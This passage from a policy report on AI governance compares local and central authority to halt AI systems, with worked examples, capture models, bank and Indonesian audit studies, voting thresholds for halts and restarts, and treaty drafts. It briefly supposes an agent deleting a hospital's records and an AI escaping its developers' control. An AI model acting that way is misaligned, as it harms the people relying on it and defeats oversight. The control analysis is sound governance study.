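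The theorem also assumes that a central government must treat every area alike. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes the resulting trade-off between inefficient uniformity under central control and inefficient spillovers under local control. But central rules can allow for local differences. The EU law on the EES start-up applied everywhere but let each crowded crossing point decide when to pause its own biometrics. A central body that can write such rules is at less of a disadvantage, although it still needs someone at the crossing point to report the length of the queue.

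*Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* repeats the common rule of thumb that a service should go to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and its costs. The rule works well for street lighting. For an AI model with users in every country, it would send every decision to the global level, including whether one hospital may disconnect an agent that is deleting its records. A drafter needs a way to weigh cross-border effects against the delay of deciding globally.

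### A worked example

Suppose a shared system starts to go wrong in region A. The local holder notices at once and halts it, which saves A from 10 units of harm (say, millions of euros). Two neighbouring regions rely on the system and lose 3 each while it is off, so the net gain is 10 − 6 = 4. A central body would have to wait for reports and check them, so its halt would come later and save A only 8. The neighbours would still lose 3 each, leaving a net gain of 2. Local authority is better here, even though the local holder did not consider the neighbours.

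Now suppose a halt makes the two neighbours lose 6 each. Region A still gains 10, so a holder that answers only to A will order the halt, even though the total is 10 − 12 = −2. A central body that counts everyone's losses would leave the system running, for a total of 0, because its own late halt would total −4. Central authority is therefore better in this case.

The answer switches at a single point between those two cases. If the neighbours lose 4 each, the local halt still comes to 2, while the central one comes to 0. Local halts do net harm only once the neighbours' combined loss passes 10. Up to that point, a larger spillover makes a halt less worthwhile whoever orders it, but the local holder's decision is still right. Koethenbuerger, an economist who re-examined Oates's theorem, likewise found that larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for centralising.

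The choice also depends on how likely each holder is to be captured. Suppose that a captured holder fails to halt the system, so that the gain is 0, and that the central body is captured 5% of the time. Its expected gain in the original case is then 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If the local holder's chance of capture is *p*, its expected gain is 4 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the central body's as long as *p* is below 52.5%. The local holder could therefore be captured half the time and still be the better choice, because it gains twice as much when it does act.

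That result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few changes to them show:

| Case | Local halt | Central decision | Local authority is better if local capture is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 52.5% |
| Central body acts faster and saves 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 | About 29% |
| Central body halves the neighbours' losses by warning them | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Never better |
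| Neighbours lose 6 each | 10 − 12 = −2 | No halt, 0 | Never better |

The two middle rows matter most for design. A central body may produce a better result than an honest, quick local holder if it can speed up its own checks or help the neighbours switch to their fallbacks before the halt begins. It could also help the neighbours while leaving the decision to the local holder, and with these numbers that would be the best arrangement, at 10 − 3 = 7.

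Capture can also cause needless halts, for example if an airline persuaded a police force to pause checks that were working well. With the original numbers, a needless halt leaves the neighbours 6 worse off and benefits nobody, which is worse than failing to act. The 52.5% figure therefore applies only where the main danger is that the holder won't use its power to halt.

### Whether capture is worse locally or centrally

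In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, the economists Bardhan and Mookherjee found with a mathematical model that local government is easier for a faction to dominate than national government only under some conditions. James Madison, the future American president, argued in 1787 that factions can dominate small political units more easily than large ones, and many people still assume this about local government.

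In their model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich citizens. Some voters are informed and judge the parties largely by their policies. The rest respond to campaign spending. Richer people are at least as likely to be informed, and some of the rich fund a lobby that gives the parties money in return for friendlier policies. Each party then chooses its policy as if it were adding up the welfare of all citizens, but with unequal weights. A poor or middle-income citizen's weight is the informed share of that class. A rich citizen's weight is:

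*informed share of the rich + (share of the rich who fund the lobby × power of campaign money × the party's chance of winning)*

The power of campaign money depends on how many voters are uninformed. If every voter is informed, money has no effect, everyone has the same weight, and the parties choose whatever is best for citizens on average. Capture consists of the extra weight in the brackets and the low weights of the less informed classes.

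If local and national elections are alike in every respect, capture is the same at both levels. Several differences can then tip the balance:

- Voters may know more about national politics because the media cover it better, and a national lobby may be harder to organise because its members are more numerous and varied. Both make local capture worse.
- Local elections may be less predictable, because each district has its own swings. A dominant party is then less sure of winning locally, so the lobby has less reason to pay it, and local capture is milder.
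- Each district may have its own safe party while the national contest is close. Local capture is then worse.
- Districts may differ in inequality. National parties can spend their money wherever it buys the most votes, which is in unequal districts with many uninformed voters. Local control then means more capture in the most unequal districts and less in the most equal ones.
- Coalition government at the national level limits capture there.

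The net effect could go either way, and Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that only evidence from a particular setting can settle it. The little evidence they cite doesn't support Madison. In a school programme in Bangladesh, for instance, aid missed its intended recipients less often at the local level than at the national level.

The model concerns elected governments, and voters don't elect AI regulators, so it applies only by analogy. Still, its point about how easily lobbies organise seems to carry over. National lobbies are supposed to be weaker than local ones because large, varied groups are hard to organise, but the few companies that build the most capable AI models can organise easily at any level. A global regulator would also let them lobby one body instead of governments in thirty capitals. The old presumption that local bodies are easier to capture looks sounder for an airport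 or a data centre, which may be the biggest employer in its district but unimportant globally.

### American banks under two sets of supervisors

American banking law allows a nearly ideal comparison of local and central regulators, because both examine the same banks. A 1994 act led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose its examiner and neither supervisor systematically examines it at worse times. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

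*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which undid some of the downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits when federal supervisors were in charge, as one would expect if those supervisors had made them deal with their problems.

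The outcomes suggest that the federal supervisors were not just too harsh. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted that it would fail.

Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else the economists tested, which suggests that state supervisors were lenient with banks to protect the local economy. Shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part. The economists found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" through which officials leave for jobs in the industry. An earlier abstract by Agarwal and colleagues had attributed some of the difference to "regulatory capture by industry constituents", so they seem to have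 changed their minds about what to call it. In the worked example, a holder that fails to halt a dangerous system out of concern for local jobs produces the same 0 as one that has taken a bribe. The remedies differ, however, because anti-corruption rules would do nothing about an honest official who is worried about unemployment.

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed the findings. They objected to some of the data and to the authorship, because two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. The point about authorship is fair, but it doesn't explain the bank failures.

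Figures in the same article allow a rough comparison with the worked example. Among state banks examined by both state regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the federal agency made 65% of the downgrades and the states made 35%. If every federal downgrade was deserved, and the states encountered the same problems about as often, the states missed roughly 46% of those problems. That is just under the 52.5% at which the example stops favoring local authority. Because the example's gains are invented, this comparison can't establish where to put a halt power, but it shows that local leniency can be large enough to decide the question.

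For AI, the study is good evidence that people who answer to different levels of authority apply identical rules differently. But a downgrade is a much milder step than a halt, and the rotation covered only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2, so the study is little guide to how the two levels behave once a firm is in deep trouble. Bank examiners also share a five-point scale, which AI regulators don't yet have, and their judgments can eventually be checked against bank failures. The "central" supervisors in the study belonged to one national government. A treaty body with staff from many governments might be tougher than its members, or it might be too afraid of offending them to halt anything.

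### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared central government audits with monitoring by villagers in 608 villages on Java that were each about to build a road with government money. Olken told some villages, chosen at random, that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In other randomly chosen villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some of those he added anonymous comment forms. Some villages got both an audit and invitations.

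Olken estimated how much the officials stole by comparing the real cost of the roads with what the village had reported, rather than relying on anyone's opinion. To work out the real cost, his engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel was in them, and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24% of the spending was missing.

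The audits cut missing spending on the roads by roughly eight percentage points, from 27.7% without an audit to 19.2% with one in the main comparison. The size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is borderline statistically significant for the roads alone (p = 0.058) and clearer when smaller connected works are included (p = 0.034), and one way of analysing the road figures reduces the estimate to 4.8 points.

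The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% and reduced the theft of wages, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Olken suggests that villagers had a personal reason to check whether they had received their pay, but could leave it to others to count the truckloads of gravel. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost, so reducing wage theft didn't change the total much. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because otherwise the village leadership could steer them to its supporters.

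Local people monitoring an AI system would probably show the same pattern. Airport passengers complain about a queue because it delays them, but nobody at the airport has much reason to find out whether the software has started letting more impostors through, so someone from outside has to check.

But even where an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money still went missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which don't prove a crime. Audited officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. A company or regulator that expects an AI audit may likewise improve whatever the auditors measure and let other things get worse.

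The villages deserve part of the credit for this result, because they supplied much of the punishment for what the central agency's auditors found. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so part of the threat was embarrassment in front of the neighbours. The audits seem to have worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimates, missing spending fell to about 6%.

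The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the bank study, but it is further from the subject. It concerns theft from small building projects, and nobody had to decide whether to stop anything. It supports giving an outside body the right to inspect local holders, but it doesn't show that the outside body should take over their power to halt.

Together, the two studies tend to suggest that local bodies are more lenient and easier to capture, but the model gives reason not to treat this as a general rule. Neither study includes an international body, so the 5% in the worked example remains a guess.

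### The case for central authority

The best argument for central authority is that some AI agents could do worldwide damage from any single country that fails to halt them. Suppose 27 countries each have their own holder of the power to halt such an agent, and each holder is captured 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is captured, leaving the world exposed, is then 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. A central holder who was captured equally often but could halt the agent anywhere would leave the world exposed 5% of the time.

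Companies may also seek out the places with the weakest oversight. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were. An AI developer that can rent computers abroad has much less to hold it back than a bank, which has branches and local customers to consider.

The reply is that the remaining 5% is a different sort of failure, because if the only holder is captured, every territory loses protection at once, whereas if one of 27 local holders is captured, the other 26 still protect their own territory. For harm that stays where it starts, the two arrangements fail equally often on average. Central supervisors can also fail. Agarwal and colleagues open their paper with the collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, which a congressional investigation blamed largely on delay caused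 by inconsistent oversight by two federal regulators.

### The case for local authority

One argument for local authority is speed. In the worked example, the local holder gets the better result because it acts before the central body has finished checking, and this head start matters more the faster an AI system does damage. A wrong local halt is also usually smaller and easier to reverse than a wrong global one. Several independent bodies may also catch a problem that one of them misses. For example, after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2019, other countries grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did.

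The people who notice a fault first may also have the most to lose from a halt. In the bank study, state supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was doing badly, which was when banks most needed a strict examiner. A district that depends on a data centre for jobs and taxes is in a similar position. Being close to the system helps a local holder notice faults but doesn't give it a reason to act on them. The neighbours have no vote in region A, so they can't remove a holder who harms them.

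These arguments mostly concern different powers. The speed argument supports local authority over short halts, where delay does more harm than a mistaken halt. The weak-point argument supports a central power to halt systems that can do harm across borders. It also supports central control over modifications, which last longer than short halts and affect everyone, but it doesn't justify removing the hospital's power to switch a system off.

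Drafters can also get the benefits of central authority without creating a new global agency. The European Parliament (2026) has asked the Commission always to consider whether improving coordination between national authorities would work better than a new agency. For halts, coordination might mean a shared register of incidents and a duty to warn neighbours. In the worked example, a warning that halved the neighbours' losses was worth 3, more than the net gain from a central halt.

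### Remedies for capture

Funding is the remedy with the most direct support, because shortages of money and staff explained part of the leniency among state bank supervisors. A treaty can set a minimum level of funding. American federal agencies already consider a state banking department's budget and professional accreditation before they accept its examinations instead of doing their own. A treaty could apply a similar check to national AI regulators and transfer the halt power to another level if a regulator falls short, so that nobody goes unprotected. The check isn't enough by itself, because the state supervisors in the study were lenient even though federal agencies accepted their examinations.

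The way a regulator is funded can also expose it to capture. Small American banks tend to prefer state charters partly because the supervisory fees are lower. A regulator that depends on fees from companies that can leave has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It would be safer to charge each company a levy that it owes whichever regulator supervises it, and to share the proceeds among the regulators.

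Fixed terms of office protect an official from dismissal for halting a powerful company's system. Drafters often add a waiting period before the official may take a job in the industry, to address the revolving door, though the bank study found no sign that the revolving door caused leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* and found that more of them left for private firms when the industry was booming. An AI regulator hiring during an AI boom will struggle to attract engineers, and a long waiting period would make that harder. Long terms can also weaken accountability, since the Indonesian village heads who behaved best under audit were those who would soon face the voters. A single term of five or six years, with a public audit before it ends, might be a tolerable compromise, but nobody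 seems to have tested one for this purpose.

Publishing reasons for a halt takes little effort, and a court can give them force by checking the evidence behind them. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a rule that made lorries used for international haulage return to their home country every eight weeks. It did so because the EU's legislators could not show that they had had enough information to judge whether the rule was excessive, and it did not decide that question itself. A treaty could likewise make a halt lapse if the body that ordered it can't produce the evidence it relied on.

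But publishing reasons for halts would catch only the needless ones. A captured holder usually does nothing, so it has no halt to explain. The duty therefore has to cover refusals too. If an operator, a neighbouring state or an independent tester asks for a halt, the holder should have to answer within a fixed time and publish the answer, with any security details removed. An unanswered request could pass automatically to the next level.

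That next level is the remaining remedy, a second holder who can halt the system if the first doesn't. In the worked example, suppose the local holder is captured 52.5% of the time, so that either level alone has an expected gain of 1.9. If the central body steps in whenever the local holder fails, the expected gain rises to 1.9 + (0.525 × 1.9), or about 2.9. Making the central body more honest would help less, since it would gain only 2 by itself even if nobody ever captured it.

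The calculation assumes that whoever captures one holder hasn't also captured the other. This assumption is reasonable if the local holder is protecting local jobs, but much less so if both holders depend on the same AI company for information. A second holder also adds another source of needless halts, so the arrangement better suits systems with a good fallback.

Two holders of a halt power should hold it at the same time rather than take turns. In the bank study, state and federal supervisors both oversaw the same bank in every period before the rotation began. Taking turns saved paperwork, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it made supervision markedly more lenient, because the stricter supervisor was in charge only half the time and the other could raise the bank's rating again at the next examination. A second holder also adds very little if the local holder can restart the system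 the day after the central body halts it, so a drafter who adds one also has to decide whose agreement a restart needs.

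## Setting how many must agree to halt and to restart

When several bodies share the power to halt an AI system, the treaty has to fix how many of them must agree before a halt takes effect. If the number is low, they will sometimes make a *needless halt*, switching off a safe system. If it is high, they will sometimes *miss* a halt, leaving a dangerous system running because too few of them saw the danger or were willing to act on it. Every rule allows some of both mistakes, so the right number depends on how often the bodies make each one and how much harm it does.

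### When any one holder can act

The simplest rule lets any one holder of the power to halt a system use it alone. This is fast, and it works even if every other holder is unavailable or captured. But it leaves the decision to whoever is most alarmed. Suppose five regulators examine a harmless model. If four correctly conclude that it is safe but the fifth misreads a test, the fifth can still halt it. Adding a sixth regulator would make a mistaken halt more likely, because that regulator might also misread the test.

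The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article. They considered groups of well-meaning people in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing research that could help someone make a weapon. If each person acts on their own estimate of whether the step is a good idea, the most optimistic person decides. The group then takes the step too often, even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average. They advise members to hold back somewhat, for instance by doing what a majority of the group would choose. They also described the reverse problem, in which any one member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Requiring unanimous consent for a restart creates this reverse problem.

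The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in the 1980s, for organisations choosing which projects to back. In what they called a *polyarchy*, any one of several units can accept a project, even if another has rejected it. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve it. A polyarchy accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad. If the project is a halt, a rule that lets any one of five holders act is a polyarchy, and a rule that needs all five is a hierarchy.

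A treaty can also choose a number in between. Under a *threshold rule*, a decision takes effect when at least *k* of *n* holders agree.

### The arithmetic for five holders

Suppose each holder votes for a halt with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of *n* vote for it is:

*P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*

Here *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*. For example, there are ten ways to pick two holders out of five.

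Suppose each of five holders has an 80% chance of detecting real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe system. Setting *p* to 0.05 gives the chance of a needless halt. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the chance that a necessary halt goes through, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it doesn't.

To compare the rules, suppose also that the system is dangerous in 2% of cases and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless halt. If a needless halt does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm under each rule is 0.98 × (chance of a needless halt) + 0.02 × 50 × (chance of a miss).

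| Votes needed to halt | Safe system halted | Dangerous system missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 0.222 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.029 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 0.059 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26.3% | 0.263 |
| 5 of 5 | Almost never | 67.2% | 0.672 |

Letting any two of the five holders order a halt is the best rule here. It leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a single holder, who would halt 5% of safe systems and miss 20% of dangerous ones. Requiring all five to agree does worst, because they would all notice the same danger only about a third of the time.

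Two of five stays best as long as a miss is between about 21 and 1,560 times as harmful as a needless halt. Below that range three of five is better, and above it one of five is. Someone who thinks a miss could end in human extinction will put the ratio far above 1,560 and want any single holder to be able to halt a system. That position is consistent, but it would make needless halts much more frequent. If the holders reviewed a safe system every month and made fresh mistakes each time, the probability that they would halt it at least once in a year would be about 95% under one of five, against 24% under two of five. Governments would probably abolish a power that halted safe systems that often.

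The result is more sensitive to false alarms. If each holder's false-alarm rate were 15% instead of 5%, three of five would be best. A high rate is plausible for AI because tests of models are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Regulators who treated each pass as grounds for a halt would raise many false alarms.

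### Shared data and political alliances

The table assumes that each holder errs independently. If all five rely on the same data, such as the developer's test results, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always vote alike, every threshold gives the same result as a single holder, with 5% needless halts and 20% misses.

Partial dependence also makes misses much more common. Suppose that one time in five all the holders repeat a single shared judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. If two of the five must agree to halt, the share of dangerous systems missed rises from 0.7% to 4.5%. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because 4% would be missed even if any one holder could halt a system alone.

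This could easily happen to a network of national AI regulators. Scholefield and colleagues note that a country's AI safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own territory, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. Five institutes might then cast five votes based on one test, and adding five more institutes that relied on the same test would add no new evidence. It would help more if the holders examined different evidence, with one testing the model, another reading the incident logs and a third hearing from the hospitals that use it.

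Alliances cause similar trouble. If three of the five holders always vote together, a three-of-five rule leaves the decision to whoever leads the bloc. Allies can also protect each other. Suppose neither the state that hosts the system nor its closest ally will ever vote to halt it. Under a two-of-five rule, two of the remaining three holders must then agree, and the chance of missing a danger rises from 0.7% to about 10%. Under a three-of-five rule, all three must agree, and they would miss the danger almost half the time. A treaty can reduce this risk by excluding the host state from the vote, though powerful hosts are unlikely to sign it.

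Another option is to take the votes away from governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the most advanced AI. Citizens are less likely than diplomats to vote in blocs, but they would probably all hear the same experts, so the problem of shared data would remain. An assembly also takes time to gather and deliberate, so it is better suited to decisions about the pace of development than to an emergency halt.

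### Why a restart needs its own number

It may seem natural for the votes that can halt a system to be enough to restart it as well. But the halt itself is evidence. In the example, only 2% of systems were dangerous to begin with. Once two of the five holders have voted to halt one, the chance that it is dangerous is:

*(0.02 × 0.993) ÷ (0.02 × 0.993 + 0.98 × 0.0226) ≈ 47%*

Suppose the holders then investigate the system afresh, with the same error rates as before. If all five must consent to a restart, one objection blocks it, so a safe system stays off 22.6% of the time and a dangerous one comes back 0.03% of the time. If four must consent, the figures are 2.3% and 0.7%. The same two pairs of figures appeared in the table, where the second pair was clearly better. But with a 47% chance of danger, the first pair is better, with an expected loss of 0.127 against 0.171. So with the same five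 holders and the same losses from each kind of error, any two should be able to halt the system, but all five should have to agree to restart it.

The case for requiring unanimity to restart is weak, however, because it is based on the assumption that wrongly keeping a system off does no more harm than wrongly halting it in the first place. If it does more than about 1.4 times as much harm, requiring four of five to agree is better, and a halt that lasts months could easily exceed that ratio.

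Requiring unanimity to restart is also open to abuse, because if halting is easy, each holder gains something close to a lasting veto over the system. A government whose companies compete with the system's developer would need one ally for one day to halt it, or none if a single holder can order a halt, and could then keep it off alone for as long as it liked. Repeated votes would correct honest mistakes, since a safe system would fail three fresh votes in a row only about 1% of the time, but they would not change the mind of a holder who wants the system gone. The risk of a permanent halt could also make honest holders reluctant to order a brief one, which would lead to more misses.

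One remedy is to require more votes the longer a halt lasts. For example, one holder could halt a system for three days, two for a month, and three for longer. The drafter could then reverse the usual default, so that the system restarts unless enough holders vote to keep it off, much as the World Trade Organization adopts a dispute ruling unless every member agrees to reject it. But a dangerous system would restart after a month if the third holder did not vote to keep it off.

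Another remedy is to make whoever orders a halt state in writing what would end it. An independent tester could then certify that the operator has met that condition, and the objection would lapse. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models began without any such condition. Holders who disagree about a full restart may be able to agree on a partial one, for a few users or with some functions disabled. This would be one example of the intermediate step that Rasser (2026) calls for in the title *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

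The choice of condition matters because people will try to manipulate it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers lifting limits on AI after a period without incidents, and points out that anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. Companies that want the limits lifted have an incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition without reducing the danger.

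### Who would hold the power under AI treaty proposals

Several published proposals would let an international body pause AI development, but they differ a good deal on whose agreement it would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similar but has different voting rules. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty relying on a network of AI safety institutes. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, imagines an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy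 Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Who could allow a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, subject to a veto by the US or China | The technical body, subject to the same vetoes |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A treaty agency, under a 15-member council | The agency |
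| Scholefield and colleagues | The safety institutes, with states enforcing the pause | Left open |
| Chesterman | National governments, or the UN Security Council in an emergency | Left open |

The draft by Scher and colleagues concerns *training runs*, the long computations that produce a new model. It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than some leading models of 2025 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ may start only if two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, both approve in writing.

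If monitoring then shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause the run until it judges it safe to continue. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. Either country could apparently cancel a pause of a run by one of its own companies. Even if both judged honestly and independently, and each recognised real danger 80% of the time, a justified pause would survive both vetoes only 64% of the time. National interest would probably lower that figure.

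The emergency powers in the same draft are better designed. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, no country would have a veto on the council, which would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. To keep an emergency change in force, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Exempting an activity from the limits would require a two-thirds majority, so relaxing the limits would be harder than tightening them.

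The two drafts also differ on what happens if the agency doesn't reply. Under the book's version, a developer may start a mid-sized run after thirty days without a reply, although the agency can extend the deadline. Under the American–Chinese version, the run can't start without a reply. An understaffed agency would therefore let runs start under the first rule and delay them all under the second, so the default can matter as much as the number of votes.

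The 15-member council would be more likely to order a needed halt that either superpower opposed, but it is harder to imagine either of them accepting such a council. Scher and colleagues argue that any agreement must include both countries, and that it can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve changes.

Both drafts also in effect let a single state force a halt. If a state has credible evidence that someone is breaking the treaty to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centres. This is an especially dangerous case of the unilateralist's curse. If twenty states could carry out such an attack, and each had a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly deciding it was necessary, the chance of at least one mistaken attack that year would be about 18%.

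The drafts allow force only as a last resort, require the attacker to state publicly its target and the conditions for stopping, and have the council review the attack afterwards. But where the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so it is better to write the limits down. That is a reasonable defence, although a treaty that authorises attacks may also make them easier for governments to justify.

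Under the plan from Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes would decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and states would then have to ensure its development stopped. The plan doesn't specify how many institutes must agree. It lists seven existing institutes or similar bodies, in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. With the error rates used above, letting any one of the seven order a pause would stop 30% of safe models, while requiring all seven to agree would miss 79% of dangerous ones. If a treaty gave this power to "the institutes" without specifying how many must agree, governments would be left to argue over the number during an emergency.

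Chesterman gives his agency the least power. It would set standards, collect reports and coordinate the response to an emergency, but states would take most of the action. He doubts that a state will readily report an AI that has escaped its control, noting that the Soviet Union did not at first disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Only the UN Security Council could impose sanctions or use force, and it needs nine votes out of fifteen with no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI companies, are permanent members, so each could block action against its own companies.

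### Keys to one another's computers

A more radical idea is to build the voting rule into the hardware. Finke describes schemes in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI computing centres and can halt AI development by withholding it. The computers run only while they continue to receive the keys, so a halt doesn't depend on the host government's cooperation.

Such a scheme fixes the halt and restart thresholds together. If the computers need *m* of *n* keys to run, any *n* − *m* + 1 holders can stop them by refusing. With five holders and all five keys required, any one holder can halt the system and all five must agree to restart it, which gives each of them the lasting veto described above. If four keys are enough, two holders can halt the system and four can restart it. That is close to the best pair of numbers in the example, but a drafter couldn't use the keys alone to require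 two votes for a halt and three for a restart.

Keys can also fail by accident. If each holder's key failed to arrive 1% of the time, a system that needed all five would stop needlessly in about 5% of cases. If it needed only four, that would fall to about 0.1%. A government could also withhold its key to win an unrelated argument over trade.

The technology is not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could control the other chips it communicates with and might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. Those methods are meant to check that states keep a treaty, which is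 easier than giving a rival government the power to switch off a country's computers. Finke regards joint keys as the hopeful scenario and plans for a treaty without them.

### How the agreements would end

Lifting an AI treaty's limits is the largest restart, and older treaties offer little guidance on how to do it. Finke examined eight agreements on arms and the environment and found that none lists conditions for ending the treaty because its aim has been achieved. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

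The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers have shown over years that they can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and strong controls on misuse are in place. The United States and China would both have to approve any relaxation, so either could keep the limits in force indefinitely.

Finke's agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A deadlock would therefore help a state that wants the limits gone, which only has to refuse every proposal and every extension, whereas under the American–Chinese draft a deadlock helps whoever wants the limits to stay. A drafter needs to decide which result of a deadlock is safer and write it down, as the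 US–Canadian commission that regulates Lake Ontario has done for deadlocks on its board.

Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. That would remove the single-state veto, but states left out of the group might not sign.

A state could also get around a vote by leaving the treaty early. Scher and colleagues would require it to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large collections of AI chips during that time. Even after leaving, it could face attack under the treaty if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke proposes only four months' notice, so that signatories could respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long.

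The shorter period suits a treaty that can't control outsiders, but it weakens every threshold the treaty sets, because a state that loses a vote can escape the result in four months. The longer period works only if the state gives up its chips. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and sanctions have not stopped its weapons programme.

### Objections to a global authority

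Some critics reject all of these arrangements. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by the American think tank R Street, calls global control of AI through a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". It argues that no major power will restrict itself while its rivals are improving their AI, and that reducing one danger to humanity can create another, including war. It accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses, but recommends relying mainly on informal norms and constant communication between countries.

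The warning about war applies directly to the clauses on Protective Actions. Chesterman points out that states have given up chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons on the understanding that their opponents would too, so the claim that rivals will never agree is too sweeping. But he adds that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and AI weapons may be neither. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

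Giving each major power a veto would partly answer the objection, because a government gives up much less when nobody can halt its systems without its consent. But the treaty would then be weakest against the countries with the most advanced AI. Chesterman describes the general problem: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members."

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That would be a bad time to decide how many states must agree to a halt or a restart, because frightened negotiators would be inclined to let any one state order a halt and to require unanimity for a restart. Together, those rules would let any state stop a system and keep it stopped indefinitely.

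## Writing graded powers to depart from a shared rule: river commissions

In December 2016, Canada and the United States settled who could override the formula for Lake Ontario's outflow. Within five months the lake was flooding homes. Their arrangement is useful to treaty drafters because it has four grades of departure from the formula, and sets out who may use each one, within what limits, and how to return to the formula. Drafters can also take warning from other rivers. Laos built a dam on the Mekong over its neighbours' objections, and India has suspended its water treaty with Pakistan.

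### The formula and the people around it

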